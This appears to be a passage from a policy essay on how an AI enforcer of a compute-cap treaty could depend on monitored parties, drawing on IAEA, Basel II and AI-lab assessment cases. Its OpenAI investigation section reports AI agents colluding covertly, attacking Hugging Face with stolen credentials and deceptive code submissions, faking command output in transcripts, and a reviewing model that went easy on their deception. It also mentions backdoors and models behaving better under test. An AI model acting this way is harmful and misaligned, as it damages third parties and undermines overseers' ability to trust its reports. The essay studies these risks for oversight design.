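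War can also make cheating more common, because a state that has been bombed may want a nuclear weapon more. If 20% of such states cheat and 60% of the honest ones withhold data, the probability that a state withholding data is cheating is 25%. That is higher than in the peacetime example, even though the refusal is much weaker evidence. Iran's critics and defenders could agree on how strong the evidence from its refusal is and still disagree about how likely cheating was before taking the refusal into account.

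It is in every operator's interest to prove its exact figure to a sceptical enforcer only if proof is easy and safe to provide. An AI company that fears helping its rivals has an innocent reason to withhold evidence, as does a state that fears an air raid.

An AI enforcer could easily misuse the arithmetic by treating repeated refusals as independent evidence. A cheat is four times as likely as an honest state to refuse a request. If a state refuses three requests and the enforcer multiplies the odds of cheating by four each time, it arrives at a probability of 77%. But a state that refuses once because of a war will probably refuse the next two requests for the same reason, so the correct probability may still be close to 17%, as it was after the first refusal.

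A better way to learn more is to offer something that only a cheat would have reason to refuse. Suppose the enforcer offers all 23 withholding states an inspection that reveals only whether a state is complying. If a quarter of the honest states and 90% of the cheats refuse, the chance that a refusing state is a cheat rises to 43%. In February 2026 the IAEA made a similar offer, to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at a government office in Tehran instead of on the site. By June it had not examined the design. That is somewhat more suspicious than the refusal of a site visit, but the design information might also have revealed the plant's location.

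Nobody knows how often honest or cheating states withhold information under any treaty. Few states have been caught cheating, and those that were never caught would count as honest in the data. Even if an AI enforcer did the calculation perfectly, its answer would depend on a guess about how often honest states withhold information, so it should report a range.

### Four responses to a refusal

The harshest response is to presume a breach when a state withholds information. A state would then gain nothing by hiding a violation, since the enforcer would punish it anyway, and the enforcer would need no intelligence from other states. But most of the states it punished in peacetime would be innocent. In the wartime example, where 20% of states cheat and 60% of the honest ones withhold data, 48 of every 64 states it punished would be innocent.

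A false accusation can do great harm. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that a finding of non-compliance does not establish that a state has a secret weapons programme, and that the nuclear treaties do not define the term. Israel nevertheless began its strikes one day after the IAEA board's finding, and reports suggested that Israel had timed the strikes to follow the finding and used it to justify war.

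An enforcer should keep three findings separate: that a state refused access, that its compliance cannot be verified, and that it broke the underlying rule. Najafi argued that Iran could not "remedy" a violation that the agency had not established. This is a fair objection to a finding that Iran broke the rule, but not to the other two.

Presuming a breach is much more reasonable when the consequences are small and reversible. If an operator's sensors are off, for instance, the enforcer could deduct a month of full-power computing from the operator's next allowance without declaring that anybody did a banned run.

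The enforcer could instead punish the refusal itself, starting with a light penalty and increasing it. It can prove that a state refused without knowing what the state is hiding, so it doesn't falsely accuse anyone of a hidden run. Suppose hiding a banned run is worth 100 to a cheat, while an honest state values its military secrets at 30. Once the penalty reaches 40, the honest state allows inspection and the cheat still refuses, so a continued refusal is much stronger evidence of cheating. In wartime, though, an honest state may value its secrets at 200 and keep refusing at penalties that would make the cheat give in.

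Penalties also need to rise quickly. A penalty that starts at 10 and rises by 10 a week reaches 40 only in the fourth week, when the thousand-chip data centre described earlier would have nearly reached the cap. States must also be willing to impose penalties. Syria lost some of its treaty rights but conceded nothing. The Security Council imposed a series of sanctions on Iran after the board's referral in 2006, but two of its permanent members condemned the 2026 referral in advance.

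Outside intelligence also reduces a state's leverage by making refusal less useful for hiding something. But the enforcer then depends on whoever supplies the intelligence instead of on the monitored party.

A treaty could settle access rights before any dispute began by specifying which instruments operators must install, how many visits inspectors may make, and how inspectors must protect secrets. Honest states also refuse routine inspections less often, because agreeing to one is not a concession and does not imply that they are under suspicion. If the share of honest states that refuse fell from 20% to 2%, the probability that a refusing state is cheating would be 68%.

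A legal right of access does not guarantee access. The IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. The right works better if the monitored party automatically loses something when it withdraws access. For example, an operator's licence to use a large cluster could expire every month unless the enforcer had received that month's readings.

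| Response | Monitored party's leverage | False accusations | Dependence on states that supply intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume a breach | Little, if members carry out the punishment | Many (19 out of 23 in the example) | None |
| Graduated penalties for refusing | Falls as penalties rise | Few, because the refusal is easy to prove | None |
| Outside intelligence | Falls if the intelligence is good | Depends on the supplier's accuracy and honesty | Heavy |
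| Fixed access rights | Little, until the party blocks access anyway | Few | Little, until the party blocks access |

Fixed rights backed by quick penalties for refusing look like the best combination for a cap on training runs. An innocent operator could avoid the penalties by letting the instruments run, provided the treaty protected the operator's secrets well. Intelligence would be most useful for deciding where to look, particularly for undeclared data centres.

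### Relying on other states' intelligence

Few states can watch their rivals closely from space or intercept their communications. An enforcer that uses intelligence from those that can has to judge reports whose sources and methods it usually cannot see. It still depends on others for information, but the supplier is now another member of the treaty, with its own interest in the result.

Suppose an intelligence agency reports on the 23 withholding states and accuses 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest states. A state it accuses then has a 79% chance of being a cheat, which might justify strong action. If the supplier is instead a rival that accuses 90% of the cheats but also half of the honest states, the chance is only 27%. The two sets of reports could look equally convincing, so the enforcer would need a record of how often each supplier's past accusations had proved correct. In 2003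 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

A supplier of information can distort enforcement without making a false claim. If it passes on everything it learns about its rivals and nothing about its allies, the enforcer will catch only the rivals, even if the enforcer reasons impartially. Data centre operators in allied countries would then have more freedom to break the cap. Because they would benefit from a lasting shift in enforcement, this could amount to capture on their behalf, even if they did nothing to cause it.

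Cooperation with intelligence agencies can also make honest states less willing to share information. Iran has cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information among its reasons for keeping inspectors out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). If a government suspects that whatever it tells an enforcer will reach its enemies, it has more reason to refuse, and its refusal is then weaker evidence that it is cheating.

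Evidence that several parties can check for themselves carries less risk of capture. The IAEA relied on commercial satellite images to follow activity at Isfahan, and other governments can buy and examine similar images. An AI enforcer could review far more images than a human team, and it could require intelligence from at least two states with opposing interests before accusing anyone. It would have to confirm that the states had not relied on the same original source. If a data centre is so small that satellites struggle to detect it, there may be no second source, and an inspection may be the only way to test the first.

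### An enforcer that cannot bargain

Suppose a state closes all ten of its large data centres to inspectors, then offers to reopen eight if the enforcer drops its inquiry into the other two. A human agency would have good reason to accept, since eight open sites are better than none. Because the state can foresee this, it has a reason to close all ten.

An AI enforcer could bind itself in advance to a published rule that any site closed to inspectors loses its licence, whatever happens at the other sites. The state would then lose eight licences and gain nothing by closing the eight innocent sites. Human agencies can announce the same rule, but the people in charge may change their minds when the state offers a deal. An AI enforcer's developers could fix the rule in ordinary software that the AI system cannot alter, and outsiders could test copies of the system with hundreds of tempting offers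 to see whether any gave in.

The rule should let the enforcer accept partial access. The enforcer could inspect eight of ten sites without excusing anything at the other two. A rule that refused all partial access would have prevented the IAEA's inspections in Tehran in the autumn of 2025.

Binding the enforcer to a rule removes the bargain, but the enforcer still would not know what is happening in the two closed data centres. The rule might help indirectly by persuading more honest states to cooperate. If the share of honest states that refuse fell from 20% to 5%, the chance that a refusing state was a cheat would rise, but only to 46%. The enforcer would still be withdrawing licences without knowing whether there had been a banned run.

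A fixed rule can also be wrong for an unforeseen situation. The treaty could include an exception for war, but someone would have to decide when the exception ends. Grossi and Iran have disagreed about this, and a state that wanted to hide something would always say that the danger continued. The treaty could instead allow a delay of, say, 30 days after an attack, during which the state would have to shut down the affected chips. Confirming the shutdown would require an instrument that worked without visits, such as a meter at an electricity substation, but the instrument might not survive an attack on the site.

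The members would also keep the power to override the enforcer, and they would probably want it in case the rule gave a wrong result. A state that could no longer bargain with the enforcer would bargain with the members instead, as Iran did in 2021. Requiring a large majority and a public explanation for any override would make this harder, but it would also make a real mistake slower to correct.

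Withheld information is especially harmful to enforcement of a cap on computing because the evidence doesn't last. Inspectors found Syria's rockets more than twelve years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and if they find Iran's uranium they can still weigh it. But a finished AI model is a file that an operator can quickly copy elsewhere, and the operator can immediately return the chips that trained it to ordinary use. By mid-November 2026, the IAEA had been shut out of the bombed sites in Iran for about 17 months. In that time, a thousand chips could have reached the AI treaty's computing cap about 18 times.

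## Whether equal expertise removes the dependence

In Iran, the IAEA's inspectors knew how to weigh uranium but could not get to it. An AI enforcer that gets inside a data centre may still need the operator's engineers to explain what it is looking at. Optimists expect it to avoid this dependence by knowing as much about AI as the companies it monitors.

Today's regulators have far less expertise than the AI companies they oversee. Von Knebel explains in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that almost everyone who understands frontier AI works for the companies that build it, and that regulators struggle to match their pay. Agencies can borrow staff from industry or let companies try out products under supervision, but von Knebel warns that such schemes may deepen the dependence if an agency never develops its own expertise.

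An AI enforcer could close much of the gap in expertise, since skill held in software is easy to copy. But it would still have to get private facts, such as what an operator's chips computed on a given day, from the operator or from an instrument.

Suppose an operator reports one continuous training run as two separate runs. A model trained from scratch makes many more errors at first than one that continues from earlier training. An enforcer that knows this can tell from the error rates at the start of the second run that it continued the first. If the operator recorded only power use, the enforcer can't use this knowledge. The knowledge also helps little if the operator writes the log itself and knows how to invent convincing error rates.

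### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank supervisors are specialists with legal access to a great deal of private data, so their record is a useful test of how much expertise reduces dependence on the monitored parties.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Until 2007, a German bank's capital requirement depended on broad categories of loan. That year, Germany introduced Basel II, an international standard that let banks instead use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower requirement. The supervisor had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

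In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the change with loan records from Germany's central bank. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved the models. Suppose two banks lend to the same toolmaker, and each estimates the chance that it will default within a year. Only the first bank's loan has moved to the new system, so only that bank's estimate affects how much capital it needs. The two estimates should still be about the same, because they measure the same risk.

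The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than other estimates for the same firm in the same year. For a typical borrower, with a 0.38% chance of default, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues also found that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. If the rules had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than the rules required.

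The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Their underestimates were also larger where they had more to gain, at banks that were short of capital and for low-risk borrowers, for whom a small reduction in the estimate produces a large saving under the formula.

Banks that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. They increased lending most to firms with low estimated risk, as the reform's designers had intended, but the banks understated those firms' risk the most. Only the largest banks could afford the new system, so they grew at the expense of smaller ones. Behn and colleagues did not weigh these drawbacks against benefits such as the extra credit, and they acknowledge that other explanations of their results are possible.

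### Whether a better supervisor would have noticed

A better supervisor could probably have found the pattern in the same data, because three economists did. They compared banks with one another, which nobody can do from a single bank's files. An AI supervisor could repeat the comparison every night for every borrower that two banks shared.

The comparison works only while some estimates have no effect on capital. The banks eventually had to move all their loans to the new system, after which they would have the same incentive to distort every estimate, and the supervisor would have no unbiased estimates to compare them with.

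Supervisors can also check a bank's estimates against actual defaults, but this is slow. Suppose a bank reports an average default risk of 0.30% when the true figure is 0.38%. Among 1,000 loans, the supervisor should expect about four defaults in a year instead of three, a difference too small for any amount of skill to detect. Among 100,000 loans, it should expect 380 instead of 300. That difference is clear, though a recession could also explain it, and by then the bank has had a year of cheap lending. The supervisor would also still not know which borrowers' estimates were too low.

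The underestimation was also hard to spot, because a bank's default estimate for an existing customer did not change when the bank moved that customer to the new system. Estimates fell further below actual default rates for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before it, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

Behn and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Part of what a bank knows about a borrower is judgement, such as a loan officer's doubts about a new manager. A bank that gains from low estimates has less reason to include such doubts in its models, and if nobody records them, even a highly skilled supervisor could not recover them.

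An AI enforcer would have to adapt the economists' method, because data centres do not share training runs as banks share borrowers. It could compare how much computation each operator reports per unit of electricity. An operator whose chips seemed unusually inefficient might be leaving some of their work out of the log. The comparison would not reveal these omissions if all the operators left out the same share.

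A simpler rule would reduce the need for skill. The German results were worse where the rules gave banks more discretion by letting them estimate the size of their losses as well as the chance of default. The treaty could fix an efficiency figure for each type of chip, so that operators had nothing to estimate. That would be slightly unfair to an operator with a badly designed cooling system, but it would leave fewer figures to argue about.

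### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 several AI developers gave access to outsiders who shared much of their staff's expertise. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It cannot demand access or penalise anyone, so it is not an enforcer, but its work shows what experts can learn with and without a company's private data.

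From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the information Anthropic shared, which included training metrics, forecasts for a future model and the benchmark scores of internal models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

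Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but the internal scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. Before the assessment, skilled outsiders had disagreed widely about the speed-up. Mowshowitz considered it obvious, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The private data narrowed the question that their expertise had left open, but did not settle it completely.

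Few people can check METR's conclusion, so readers depend on its account much as METR depended on Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if one fears fast progress, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

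METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. As Brinsa describes it, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

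Even an expert could not have found this by reading the public version. Expertise was more useful in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a survey of how people used the model. A skilled reader can find faults like these without access to a company's confidential information.

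Access on these terms also puts pressure on the evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's notes on the process. METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's findings were unflattering, and none of this shows that it softened them, but an enforcer that could not insist on such a check would have a serious gap in its oversight.

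The terms of access vary. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the company made no redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An assessor with inside access to several companies can compare them, as Behn and colleagues compared banks.

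### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Greenblatt to investigate. Their report describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

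The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, which is METR's usual policy, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI also set the dates, though not quite as Fortune (2026) reported. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the material came from 7 July or later.

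The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough outside investigation needs, and the investigators had only some of it.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One model, which accounted for about 5% of the attackers, but not the main one |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
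| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI was more helpful than these limits might suggest. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of transcripts.

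The investigators then tested how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Their skill reduced their dependence on OpenAI, which had not offered the figure and could not easily have faked it. But OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts, so the test might not have exposed an omission from both.

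An honest company can also hand over false records without knowing it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. An AI enforcer would have to consider that an operator's own AI systems might be falsifying the logs.

In discussing their relationship with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their reason for caution was public-spirited, but a regulator that had the same worry about every company for ten years could gradually become much more lenient.

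Computing credits raise a similar problem. On a panel in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned that only people with enough computing power would be able to hold AI companies to account. An AI enforcer would need a lot of computing power, and the members should probably buy it from a supplier that the enforcer does not monitor.

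### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Several proposals would create a market for outside assessment, in which a government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, and developers hire one of them to certify that they met the goals. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the legislation so far. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered stronger legal protection failed.

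Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could stay closer to the technology, and competition might push them to develop better tests.

Competing verifiers would have an incentive to be lenient. Suppose a failed certification would cost a developer $100 million in delays. If a strict verifier would fail the developer 20% of the time and a lenient one 5% of the time, choosing the lenient one would save the developer $15 million on average, which is probably far more than any difference in their fees. Better expertise would not remove that incentive, and might help a verifier find respectable reasons to be lenient.

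Random assignment and payment from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be an obvious improvement. AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. That gives the insurer a strong reason to investigate carefully, but it still has to get the facts from the developer, and it has little reason to worry about losses too large for it to pay. Insurance would also be a poor way to enforce a cap on training runs, because a banned run might harm nobody for years and produce no claim.

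METR's refusal of payment avoids the fee but not the underlying problem, since a developer can still choose whom to let in.

### The EU's power to demand information

The European Commission can compel providers of general-purpose AI models to give it information and access. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information, misleading it or refusing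 access.

A fine for an incomplete answer deters a provider only if the Commission is likely to discover what is missing. The power to test a model is therefore more useful than the power to ask about it. Skilled officials can run the model and produce their own evidence of what it can do, rather than rely on the provider's word. They would still have to confirm that they were testing the same version that customers use.

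Testing a finished model does not show how much computing went into training it, or what the company did with it before release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which makes it debatable whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The AI Office also draws on the same small pool of experts as everyone else. METR, one of the organisations that give it technical assistance, relies on companies for access.

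### Influence over the rules

Companies can also influence how much an enforcer may demand. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
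|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees identified the channel closest to information dependence in just over half the interviews. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy, though many worried about industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and had much less to say about enforcement. The sample was small, and the table probably prompted some of the answers.

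Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of laws. They state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles are also a poor place to look for information dependence, since journalists are more likely to hear about a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign than about an official who quietly accepted a company's figures.

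Both studies are mostly about how rules are written, as Stigler's theory was. They give some reason to expect companies to lobby for the kind of redaction rights that Anthropic and OpenAI had. Even an enforcer with perfect expertise could not make up for a treaty that let operators decide what it saw.

### An enforcer built by a company it monitors

Only a few companies can build frontier models, so the treaty's members might have to get the enforcer's model from a company that the enforcer would monitor. The enforcer would then get its expertise, as well as its facts, from that company.

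The OpenAI investigation was a small version of this. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

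The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted Sol to be lenient, or that Sol favoured OpenAI as a company. The worry for an enforcer is that a supplier's training could unintentionally produce such habits, and that the supplier would have little reason to remove those that suited it.

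The supplier would also control how well the enforcer could work. Sol's safety filters interfered with the analysis at first because the material was about hacking, and OpenAI had to switch them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit on Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. OpenAI made both changes, but a company under investigation could give technical reasons for not doing so. If the enforcer ran on the company's servers, the company might also see what the enforcer was asking about.

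Finally, the members would depend on the supplier to tell them about the model's flaws. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. That review may well catch mistakes, but it isn't independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

The members could remove some of these risks by insisting on their own copy of the model, run on their own machines. The supplier could then no longer slow the model down, change it without notice or monitor the questions put to it. The members would have to pay for the machines and protect the copy from theft, and a company might refuse to hand over its most valuable product. They might settle for an older model, which could be good enough to enforce a cap on computation. Ordinary software can add up the computation used, so the model would mainly have to judge explanations and decide where to send inspectors.

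Public development would go further, because the members would also control the training. It would be slow and expensive, and the public laboratory would have to recruit from the same companies, which would bring back the revolving door. Frontier models take far more than 10^24 operations to train, so the members would also need an exemption from their own treaty's cap to build one. Some states would see a public project with that exemption as the most dangerous AI developer.

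Buying models from several companies would be quicker. The members could forbid any model to judge its own maker, and send an inspector whenever two models from rival companies disagreed. This should work fairly well against favouritism, because each company would want a different party to benefit. It would work less well against errors that the models share, which are common even between companies, or against a looser reading of the cap that would suit every supplier. It would also multiply the costs, and a model might judge its maker's rivals unfairly harshly.

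Outside testers could test directly for favouritism by writing fictional cases, attributing each one to the supplier in one version and to a rival in another, and comparing the verdicts. With about 900 cases under each name, they would usually notice a drop in the detection rate from 85% to 80%. That would be a lot of work for human inspectors but little for software. However, this test would miss a hidden backdoor. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment. To investigate further, testers would need the training data, which only the supplier could provide.

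It would be safest to combine these remedies.

### Separating skill from facts in a test

Some evidence suggests that access to facts matters more than skill. In Balakavi's experiment with sales calls, newer models were no better than older ones at spotting bad deals when they had only the interested party's word. But the experiment covered one narrow task, and nobody has directly compared the effects of access to facts and skill in an enforcement setting.

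Researchers could do so cheaply with the German loans. They could give experienced supervisors and AI systems the records as they stood at the end of 2008, and ask which banks' estimates would turn out to be too low. Some would see only one bank's files, while others would see every bank's loans and interest rates. The researchers could check the answers against recorded defaults up to 2012. They would have to remove the banks' names and disguise the data, since an AI system's training data may include accounts of the results.

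If the AI systems did nearly as well with one bank's files as with all the records, expertise would remove most of the dependence. If they beat the supervisors in both conditions but still missed most of the bad estimates with one bank's files, members should buy independent records before a better model.

A similar test is possible for AI developers. After two years, say, Anthropic could release the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, which would by then be less useful to competitors. Before the release, other experts would record estimates based only on the public version. They would estimate again after seeing the evidence, and the change would show how much the missing facts had mattered. Mowshowitz supports having the US Congress subpoena the full evidence now, which would be quicker.
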